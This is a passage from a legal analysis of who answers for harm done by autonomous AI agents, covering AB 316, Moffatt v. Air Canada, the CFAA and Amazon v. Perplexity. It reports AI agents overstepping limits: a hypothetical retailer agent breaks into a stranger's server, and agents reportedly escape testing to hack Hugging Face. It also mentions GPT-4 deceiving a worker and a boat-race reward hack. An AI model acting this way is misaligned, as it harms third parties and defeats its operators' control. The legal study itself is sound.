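The law has sometimes made one person answer for another being without treating that being as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang point to Roman law, which denied enslaved people legal personhood but still made masters liable for business deals that the people they enslaved made. If the master had ordered the deal, he was liable in full. Otherwise he could be liable up to the value of a fund that the enslaved person managed. Modern courts make owners pay for harm done by their animals, though an animal can't be sued. These examples show that a legislature or a court could create such a rule for software, but not that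 the employer's rule already covers it.

### Ayres and Balkin: judge the people by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI programs lack intentions but argue that this should make little difference. They observe that the law already has two ways of dealing with cases where intentions can't be known. A court can presume that someone meant the foreseeable consequences of an act, or it can ignore intentions and ask whether the conduct was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. For example, a court could presume that the retailer's agent intended to enter the server, because entry was the obvious result of typing in a password.

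They also explain why this would not be unfair. The law usually requires proof of what a defendant actually thought in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how they would come across, because people might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no such freedom to protect. The people and companies that use it are "the real parties in interest", and they should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

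That last principle strongly supports the haulier. The retailer would have had to pay for a clerk's break-in, so it should have to pay for the agent's. But the principle requires only that the agent be treated like a clerk, and a retailer doesn't pay for a clerk's frolic, so the principle would not make it pay for the cryptocurrency mining.

Ayres and Balkin are less clear about whose conduct the court should measure. If the court compares the agent with a careful clerk, the agent fails the test, and the retailer is liable even if it set the agent up well. If the court instead compares the retailer with a careful company setting up an agent, a careful retailer wins, as it would under ordinary negligence. Their article supports both readings. They compare AI users to employers who answer for their staff, but they also treat an objective standard for the program as a duty of reasonable care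 for the people behind it. In their main worked example, false and damaging statements by a chatbot, they choose the second approach and ask whether the designers took reasonable care. Under their argument, an operator can't escape liability just because nobody intended the harm, but a careful operator isn't necessarily liable without any carelessness of its own, as the bus company was.

### Gervais and Nay: attribute the conduct without creating a person

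Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, answer the personhood objection more directly. They separate three questions: whether something is a legal person, to whom the law should attribute an act, and how to manage and insure the risk. A court can answer the second without answering the first. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a US appeals court treated an algorithm's video recommendations as TikTok's own expression without having to decide whether the algorithm was a person or give it any rights.

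On this view, greater autonomy is a reason to hold the operator responsible. Agency law generally presumes that people who delegate discretion accept the risk of how the agent uses it, and an operator usually knows more about its system than a stranger does. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's actions went beyond what a person had asked for.
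- Goal persistence: whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its objective.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment.
- Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk field, such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people.

The first two factors would help the haulier, since the agent chose the break-in itself and did so to get past a gap in its data. Reliance is irrelevant, because the haulier had never dealt with the agent. Whether opacity helps the haulier depends on the logs. If the retailer can't explain what its agent did, Gervais and Nay would allow a court to draw an adverse inference. The context counts against the haulier, because a report on delivery prices is very low-risk office work.

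The list gives a judge no rule for weighing two strong factors against a weak one. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, recommend the factors to litigators for organizing evidence, but caution that they are not yet elements of a recognized legal test. They also leave open which company should pay. Gervais and Nay would distribute responsibility among developers, operators, users and those who built the system into a workflow, according to what each shaped. That is a sensible way to divide the loss in the end, but it is less useful to a haulier deciding whom to sue first. The employer's rule is simpler for the victim because it identifies one defendant.

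### Why an operator may not be like an employer

An employer can interview applicants, train them, warn them and fire them, but most operators of AI agents rent a model that another company has trained, and they can't see why it does what it does. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggested that vicarious liability might supply precedents for AI agents, but warned that an owner who counsels an agent to behave better can't be sure this will work. Dismissal doesn't deter a model either, and if one operator stops using it, thousands of other customers may still be running it.

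This weakens the case for making operators pay even when they took care, since employers' liability is partly meant to make employers choose and supervise their staff well. It may also make the result in the Maine case hard to apply to AI agents. The restaurant's owner could show that it had trained its staff and fired the offender, but an operator has only rough equivalents of training and firing.

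But operators also have powers that the bus company lacked in 1862, when it could do little more than print instructions on a card. The retailer can test the agent on a task hundreds of times before it touches anything real, record every command, block all but a few websites and stop the agent within seconds. Employers can't see inside their employees' heads either, and Stanford HAI concedes that an agent's unexplained behavior may be no harder to understand than a human's. The difference in training is real, but the operator's greater control is often a reason to hold it responsible.

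Herbosch objects to the starting point, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would shift attention from the operator, the focus of employers' liability, to the developer. The two approaches can coexist, though. A bus company answers for its driver, and it may have a claim against the brake manufacturer if the brakes fail.

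Even if we accept the comparison, it doesn't always identify the operator as the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbor authority rented out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the authority liable, not the firm renting the crane, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. A developer arguably resembles the harbor authority, since its training shaped how the agent works, while the operator only sets the tasks. But the operator also decides what the agent can access and can stop it during the job, which makes the operator look more like the employer, and the developer may not even know the job exists. A judge could still reasonably hesitate over who counts as the employer of a rented agent.

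The comparison also fails once the victim has been paid. An employer that pays for its employee's wrong can in theory recover the money from the employee, though employers rarely try. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed this against a truck driver who had carelessly injured his own father at work. An AI agent has no money to recover, so the retailer would have to seek repayment from the developer or the software supplier, as far as its contracts with them allow.

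## The defense that the AI acted on its own: Air Canada and California's AB 316

An operator that convinces a court that its agent is not like an employee may go further and argue that the agent, not the company, caused the harm. The best-known example of this defense is a dispute over a few hundred dollars involving a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Legislative analysts in California cited the case in 2025, shortly before the state banned the defense in AB 316.

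### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline had reduced fares for bereaved travelers, and that someone who had already traveled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's date. The second claim was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days after the conversation. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

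Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, noted that the airline didn't explain why, and wrote that it was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase that made the case famous is Rivers's reading of an argument the airline had barely made, although a BBC report quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) attributes it to the airline itself. Taken literally, Air Canada's argument would also have freed the company from liability for what its human staff told customers.

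Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline didn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. But Rivers didn't examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, since the airline had given him no information about it. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company could avoid liability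 by proving that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. Rivers awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and later members of that tribunal don't have to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. A judge elsewhere could still find the reasoning persuasive, but it wouldn't help the haulier much. The retailer's agent did its damage on the haulier's server rather than on the retailer's own website,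 and the haulier never relied on anything the agent told it.

### Section 1714.46, clause by clause

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote California's AB 316 with harms other than hacking in mind. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*), and it became section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The section has three short subdivisions (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

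**Subdivision (a)** defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected this definition to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models (*AB 316*, 2025). The definition clearly covers the retailer's agent, but probably not a simple script that copies the same file every night, because the script infers nothing.

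Subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute doesn't define "autonomously". The ban applies as soon as the plaintiff alleges that AI caused the harm, so the haulier wouldn't have to prove this first.

Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* applies the three verbs to the developer of the underlying model, the company that customizes it, the company that builds it into a product and the business that deploys it. The deployer can't use the defense even if it has little idea how the model works. An evaluator that runs a model in a test would presumably be "using" it too, so a laboratory and its evaluator could blame each other, but neither could argue that the AI acted on its own.

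**Subdivision (c)** still lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senate amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the point.

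The drafting is untidy because an affirmative defense is normally one the defendant must prove, such as that the plaintiff sued too late, whereas causation and foreseeability are usually part of the plaintiff's case. A court could still understand what the legislature meant.

The words "person or entity" matter more, because they presumably exclude the agent itself. The retailer can ask a jury to put 30% of the fault on its software supplier, but presumably not on the agent. If software counted as an "entity", defendants could use the exception to make the very defense the law bars. However, in July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms, according to Claims Journal (2026). Such a firm would be an entity, so another defendant could ask a jury to blame it, even if it had no money to pay its share.

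### One lawsuit under the statute

Suppose the haulier sues the retailer for negligence in California. The retailer's lawyers draft every argument they can think of.

| What the retailer pleads | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent chose to log in. We didn't." | Barred | Subdivision (b) describes exactly this defense |
| "The agent is a separate entity and answers for itself." | Barred | This is Air Canada's argument as Rivers understood it |
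| "The agent's own decision broke the link between our open connection and the damage." | Almost certainly barred | It treats the agent's autonomy as a superseding cause |
| "Our agent copied the prices, but a human hacker wiped the bookings." | Allowed | It disputes causation |
| "We tested the agent, restricted its access and monitored it." | Allowed | The haulier has to prove carelessness, and this answers it |
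| "Our software supplier disabled the login block without telling us." | Allowed | It concerns the fault of another company |
| "The haulier's own employee published the password." | Allowed | It concerns the haulier's comparative fault |
| "The haulier sued too late." | Allowed | It is another affirmative defense |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this behavior." | Borderline | It may concern what people could know, or only the agent's independence |
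| "We told the agent to use our own files, and it disobeyed." | Borderline | The instruction is evidence of care, but the disobedience is no excuse |
| "The fault lies in the developer's model." | Borderline | The retailer must point to something the developer did wrong |
| "The agent was acting outside its job." | Borderline | It matters only if the haulier relies on the rules for employers |

The defense that nobody could have foreseen the AI's behavior will probably cause the most argument, because the legislative record supports both sides. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but it also preserves evidence of foreseeability. The first statement seems to be left over from before the September amendments, since the privacy committee had already quoted it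 from another committee's analysis in May. The haulier's lawyers would still cite it, but courts usually start with the text of a statute, which here favors the retailer.

A judge could deal with this by limiting the defense to what a careful company would have foreseen. That would allow the retailer to argue that such a company, knowing what was publicly known at the time, would not have expected an office agent to log in to a stranger's server, but not that the open connection is irrelevant because the agent acted on its own. Both arguments would use much of the same evidence, so the judge might have to let the jury see the logs and then instruct it on what it may conclude from them.

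The Assembly's analysis gives the example of a company that skips several recommended tests of its navigation software, including tests of how it handles construction zones. A self-driving car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian wins by proving that the design or testing was poor, regardless of what the software "decided" to do. The company can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have included a manual override.

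Similarly, the retailer would be blaming the machine if it argued that the developer's model is unpredictable. But subdivision (c) allows it to argue that the developer knew the model ignored limits on access and didn't tell the retailer, because it would then be blaming a company.

The privacy committee raised, but did not answer, the question of whether owners of a "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers have long argued about an employee's "frolic". If the haulier claims only that the retailer was careless, the scope of the agent's duties doesn't matter.

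### Why it is neither strict liability nor a presumption

Suppose the haulier proved only that the agent entered its server and destroyed its data. The haulier would win under strict liability. It would also win under a presumption of responsibility, unless the retailer proved an excuse. Under section 1714.46 it would lose, even if the retailer made no argument, unless the court inferred carelessness from the break-in itself.

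TechNet predicted that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The privacy committee replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and only removed a theoretical defense. TechNet's concern was reasonable at the time, since the version before the committee had no list of preserved arguments, but it is hard to sustain after the September amendments. Both Baker Botts and Lee and colleagues read the final statute as creating no strict liability.

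AB 316 may not change the outcome of many cases. The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defense successfully, and the Assembly's analysts wrote that nobody had tested it in court. AI companies have usually relied on other defenses, such as free speech or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. AB 316 would not prevent that argument, which is about the company's own knowledge.

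The statute doesn't decide which defendant pays the victim first. Who bears the final loss still depends largely on contracts, and Baker Botts advises companies that buy AI tools to review their suppliers' indemnities and liability caps. A retailer that had paid the haulier could sue its supplier for contribution. The supplier would then be a defendant who had developed or modified AI, so it probably couldn't use the AI's autonomy as a defense. But the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff in that second lawsuit would be the retailer, so the supplier would have some room to argue that the statute doesn't apply.

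### The case for letting autonomy count

A much better argument for the defense than Air Canada's is that a company can take precautions only against dangers it has some way of knowing about. If an agent does something that no test revealed and no expert predicted, making its operator pay penalizes bad luck. The operator learns nothing about what to do differently, and it pays as much as a competitor that never tested its agent. The privacy committee accepted that such cases will arise, in which an AI tool's actions are neither what its owner wanted nor traceable to a human design choice.

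Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company authorizes a security agent to look for weaknesses within a defined environment. The agent gets around its access controls and enters a third party's systems. Neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated this.

The obvious reply is that the third party could anticipate it even less. The privacy committee made this point when it asked the bill's opponents, "What recourse would injured plaintiffs have?" It's a good question, but it is also a criticism of negligence law. AB 316 didn't change the rule that an innocent victim gets nothing if everyone else was careful.

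A careful operator can therefore still defend itself in California, as long as it argues from its own conduct. If a danger was truly unforeseeable, then in Learned Hand's terms the probability of harm looked tiny, and skipping an expensive precaution against it was not careless. Foreseeability can also limit whom a company owes a duty to and which consequences it must pay for. A retailer that had closed the connection, restricted the agent to named sites and tested it for weeks could present this defense without arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Lee and colleagues advise defendants to take this approach, because evidence of limits, controls and testing helps them more than pointing to the machine's independence. AB 316 mainly hurts operators that took few precautions and have no other defense.

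It's getting harder to show that an agent's behavior was unforeseeable, though. In May 2025 the privacy committee's analysis already described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles, hit other boats and caught fire because this scored more points. It also described how GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. A lawyer for the haulier could use both examples to argue that people had known for years that AI systems pursue goals by unwelcome means. Neither example shows that an office agent would break into a server, but the reports of July 2026 come much closer to showing it.

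An operator's own records can hurt its defense more than general knowledge can. Alston & Bird list ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions as evidence against a company that claims to have been surprised. They were writing about criminal intent, but the same evidence would count in a negligence case. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, in which case claiming surprise may sound like admitting that the safeguards were poor.

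Plaintiffs can also use an AI's autonomy in their arguments, since the statute restricts only defendants. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of incidents in which AI models acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The models' autonomy is part of the case against the companies, on the theory that nobody should release something they know they can't control. The defendants could answer with evidence about what they foresaw and how they prepared for it.

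### No ruling yet, and a bill that died in Vermont

No court appears to have published a ruling applying section 1714.46 in the first eleven months after it took effect. LASST's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cites the statute and could produce the first such ruling. But OpenAI might object that the agents did no harm "to the plaintiff", since they never attacked LASST.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company's practices were a public nuisance and that it had misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from those practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. According to Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, the complaint calls talk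 of a "rogue" agent a self-serving science-fiction story that lets OpenAI disclaim responsibility for preventable harm. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His suit is not a negligence claim, but much of the argument may still be about foreseeability, which AB 316 lets both sides dispute. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it would be risky in a negligence case, because the labs could not easily call the harm unforeseeable if they had all identified the problem before it occurred.

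The Vermont General Assembly considered almost the same law. Its *H.855* (2026) would have barred anyone who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI caused harm autonomously. The bill's exceptions were clearer than California's. One clause preserved other affirmative defenses, and another preserved evidence about causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's own negligence. This would have avoided the question of whether foreseeability is an affirmative defense.

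The House sent H.855 to its Judiciary Committee on February 3, 2026, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The legislature ended its two-year session on May 29, as VTDigger's *Debate over ICE masking bill complicates, for a moment, end of session* (2026) reported, so the bill lapsed. A legislator would have to reintroduce it for Vermont to consider it.

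## When the law requires intent: Amazon v. Perplexity and the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A company can be careless without meaning any harm, so the negligence claims that California's AB 316 leaves intact don't require intent, but laws against hacking usually do. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 with human intruders in mind. It is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue, so it could give a hacked company such as the haulier a second way to seek compensation.

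### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Act's broadest offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding one's authorization, and obtaining information from it. A victim who sues must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The haulier could probably prove most of this, because the retailer's agent passed a password check that the haulier had never authorized it to pass, copied the price lists and left the haulier with a repair bill.

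The obstacle to prosecution is the word "intentionally" in the statute. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at the retailer even knew that the agent was logging in to the haulier's server. The haulier's own lawsuit faces the same problem because it depends on a violation of the same statute.

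One clause of the Act looks more promising because it covers someone who "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that it could apply to a company that gives a capable hacking model some route to the internet and deliberately disables its safeguards. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Even if OpenAI was reckless about the risk that its agents would break in somewhere, that would not show that it intended them to.

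### The worm that spread too far

The best-known case on unintended damage is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program that copied itself from computer to computer through software flaws and guessed passwords. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting the computers, so the program checked whether each one already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the program by making their computers always report that they had one, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and in November 1988 computers crashed at universities and military sites across the country.

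Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, so it didn't matter that he had misjudged what it would do there. He received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* to support a case against AI companies, because the program did its damage without further direction from its author. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court found that a customer had adequately alleged intent after the carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage. In both cases, however, the defendant intended to access the computers involved. Morris released a program designed to enter other computers, and Porsche sent the update to its customers' cars. OpenAI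 had tried, though inadequately, to contain its agents. *Morris* would be a much better precedent against a company that sent an agent into strangers' networks as a harmless demonstration and accidentally crashed them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents did not have to decide anyone's intent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which customers can ask to find and buy things on Amazon through their own accounts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity chose not to make the Assistant identify itself, though identification would have helped Amazon block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

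The customers had consented but Amazon had not, so the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, had to decide whose permission counted. On March 9, 2026, she found that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction against the Assistant. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which concerned a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the owners' consent was not enough once Facebook had revoked the company's permission. A stay suspended the injunction during the appeal.

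On August 4, a unanimous panel of the same appeals court vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the customer's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.
3. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out, and only that browser communicates with Amazon.

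The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity wasn't either, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's, which left the customer as the one with access. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

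The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access the site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-crime claims against those customers, since the court decided that they are the ones who access its site. The court didn't address this, but it noted that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service.

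The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and did not rule on authorization or loss, as ZwillGen's *9th Circuit Addresses Agentic AI* (2026) explains. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. On August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

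### Agents that nobody directed

The Independent Tribune points out that the Perplexity ruling concerned agents acting for human users rather than fully autonomous ones. That difference matters because the court could find that the customer who had asked for a purchase on Amazon's site had meant to enter it. No customer or employee had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face.

Hugging Face would have a better argument on access than Amazon did. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no customer had sent them, although the agents passed through accounts they had taken over. If an agent is a tool, then OpenAI was the one using it. Cooley also reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where an agent has more autonomy or communicates more directly with the victim's servers.

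Hugging Face's position on intent is much weaker than Amazon's. Perplexity knew that the Assistant was entering Amazon's site and had received a letter objecting to it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack was over. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief on Perplexity's side, observes that difficult questions about AI "intent" were irrelevant to the ruling. Those questions would be central in a case about Hugging Face. If a court treated the agents as tools, it also could not use their recorded decision to attack as the missing intent, because the statute does not recognize intent in a tool.

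At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the attack. The result, he said, would read like an indictment containing a confession. The substitution conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the intent that a prosecutor lacks, since an employee can intend to break in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Ohm's own warning that autonomous systems are hard to fit into criminal statutes that depend on human intent. Similarly, Mishcon de Reya note that the basic offense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorized access, which leaves a possible gap for reckless or negligent releases.

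Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, expects the Ninth Circuit's emphasis on whose computer communicates with the website to become outdated, because more agents now run on their providers' servers. He would ask whom the agent was acting for. If it was acting for the user, the provider would be presumed to share the user's permission to enter, unless the provider was exploiting the access for its own purposes. This presumption protects the company behind the agent, so it is almost the opposite of a presumption of responsibility. It wouldn't help the retailer, which had no permission to enter the haulier's server and so had none to pass on. It also doesn't settle what should happen when an agent is acting for nobody, as OpenAI's agents arguably were once they set out to cheat.

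### Ordered, risked or unexpected

Alston & Bird distinguish three situations according to what the person running the agent wanted and knew. In the easiest case, the retailer's manager tells the agent to break into the haulier's server. Because the manager intends the break-in and uses the agent to carry it out, the CFAA applies much as it would to someone using ordinary hacking software. The retailer could be guilty too, because American law generally holds a company criminally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

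Suppose instead that the manager only asks for a complete set of prices by Monday, but knows that this agent tends to use any password it finds. Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. That would stretch the statute a long way, because foreseeability is a test for negligence, and people often foresee that something might happen without knowing that it will, let alone intending it.

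The doctrine of willful blindness partly solves the problem of proving intent. It lets a court treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this was enough to show knowledge in a patent case. Under the Court's test, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness or negligence is not enough.

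A manager who switches off the agent's logs because of what they might show could meet that test, while one who never thinks to read them is only careless. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on the hacking tests looks more like carelessness, unless internal messages show that someone left them off to avoid finding out.

Even then, willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, while the CFAA's main offense requires intentional access. Willful blindness fits California's computer crime statute better, because that law punishes people who act "knowingly and without permission" and also covers those who cause a computer to be accessed. This may explain why LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI under California law, alleged actual knowledge or willful blindness. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claims under both statutes for the same reason, but acknowledged that California's extends to a person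 "causing the access".

In the remaining situation, neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the break-in, and a conviction is very unlikely. Alston & Bird add that this holds only if there has been no similar incident before. An operator that has had one may be treated more like the manager who knew about the passwords.

Lawyers disagree about how much a first incident changes. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might act that way, and that a recurrence is "at a minimum knowing". Mishcon de Reya say only that the next company will find it harder to plead ignorance. Their claim is easier to defend, because every large AI company knew after July 2026 that its agents might break into something, but knowing of that risk is different from knowing that a particular test will end in a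 break-in.

The number of tests complicates this. Suppose each test has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, which is about the upper limit Irregular gave for its own simulations. A company running one test would have good reason to expect no break-in. If it ran 50,000, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99.3 percent. A break-in would then be practically certain, though the company couldn't predict whose computer it would involve or when it would happen. Courts have usually been reluctant to treat this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge. For example, a construction firm may know that workers tend to die on big projects, but nobody would say it knowingly killed a worker who fell.

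A prosecutor would have a better chance against a company that restarted the same test after the same kind of agent had escaped from it, as OpenAI did on July 7. But before restarting, OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew about. Relying on that fix may have been careless, yet it is also evidence that the staff did not expect another escape.

Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts should presume that an AI system's users intend its foreseeable results. This would help a prosecutor, but it raises a constitutional problem. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told the jury in a homicide trial that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors might have thought this relieved the state of proving intent. Civil courts have more freedom to use presumptions, but a civil claim under the CFAA depends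 on the same statutory wording as a prosecution, and the Ninth Circuit resolves doubts about that wording against liability in both kinds of case.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge over these hacks under the current statute. He is probably right, based on the facts made public so far.

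### The executive order and a Senate bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The order directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues quote a passage that expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. This passage fits a person who uses an agent to commit a crime much better than it fits a laboratory that has lost control of its agent.

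They conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face a legal risk that did not exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird read the order more cautiously, as a signal about enforcement that doesn't create new claims or widen the statute. The cautious reading is better, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but can't excuse them from proving intent.

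Cohen and colleagues sensibly advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and the people who approved each decision to reduce safeguards. A company could use such a record to show a jury that it took the danger seriously. But the record could also be evidence that the company knew its agents might escape, so it helps most when the precautions match the risks listed.

Congress could change the statute. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA to cover these hacks would necessarily help, because computer crime laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

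### Unfair or deceptive, without intent

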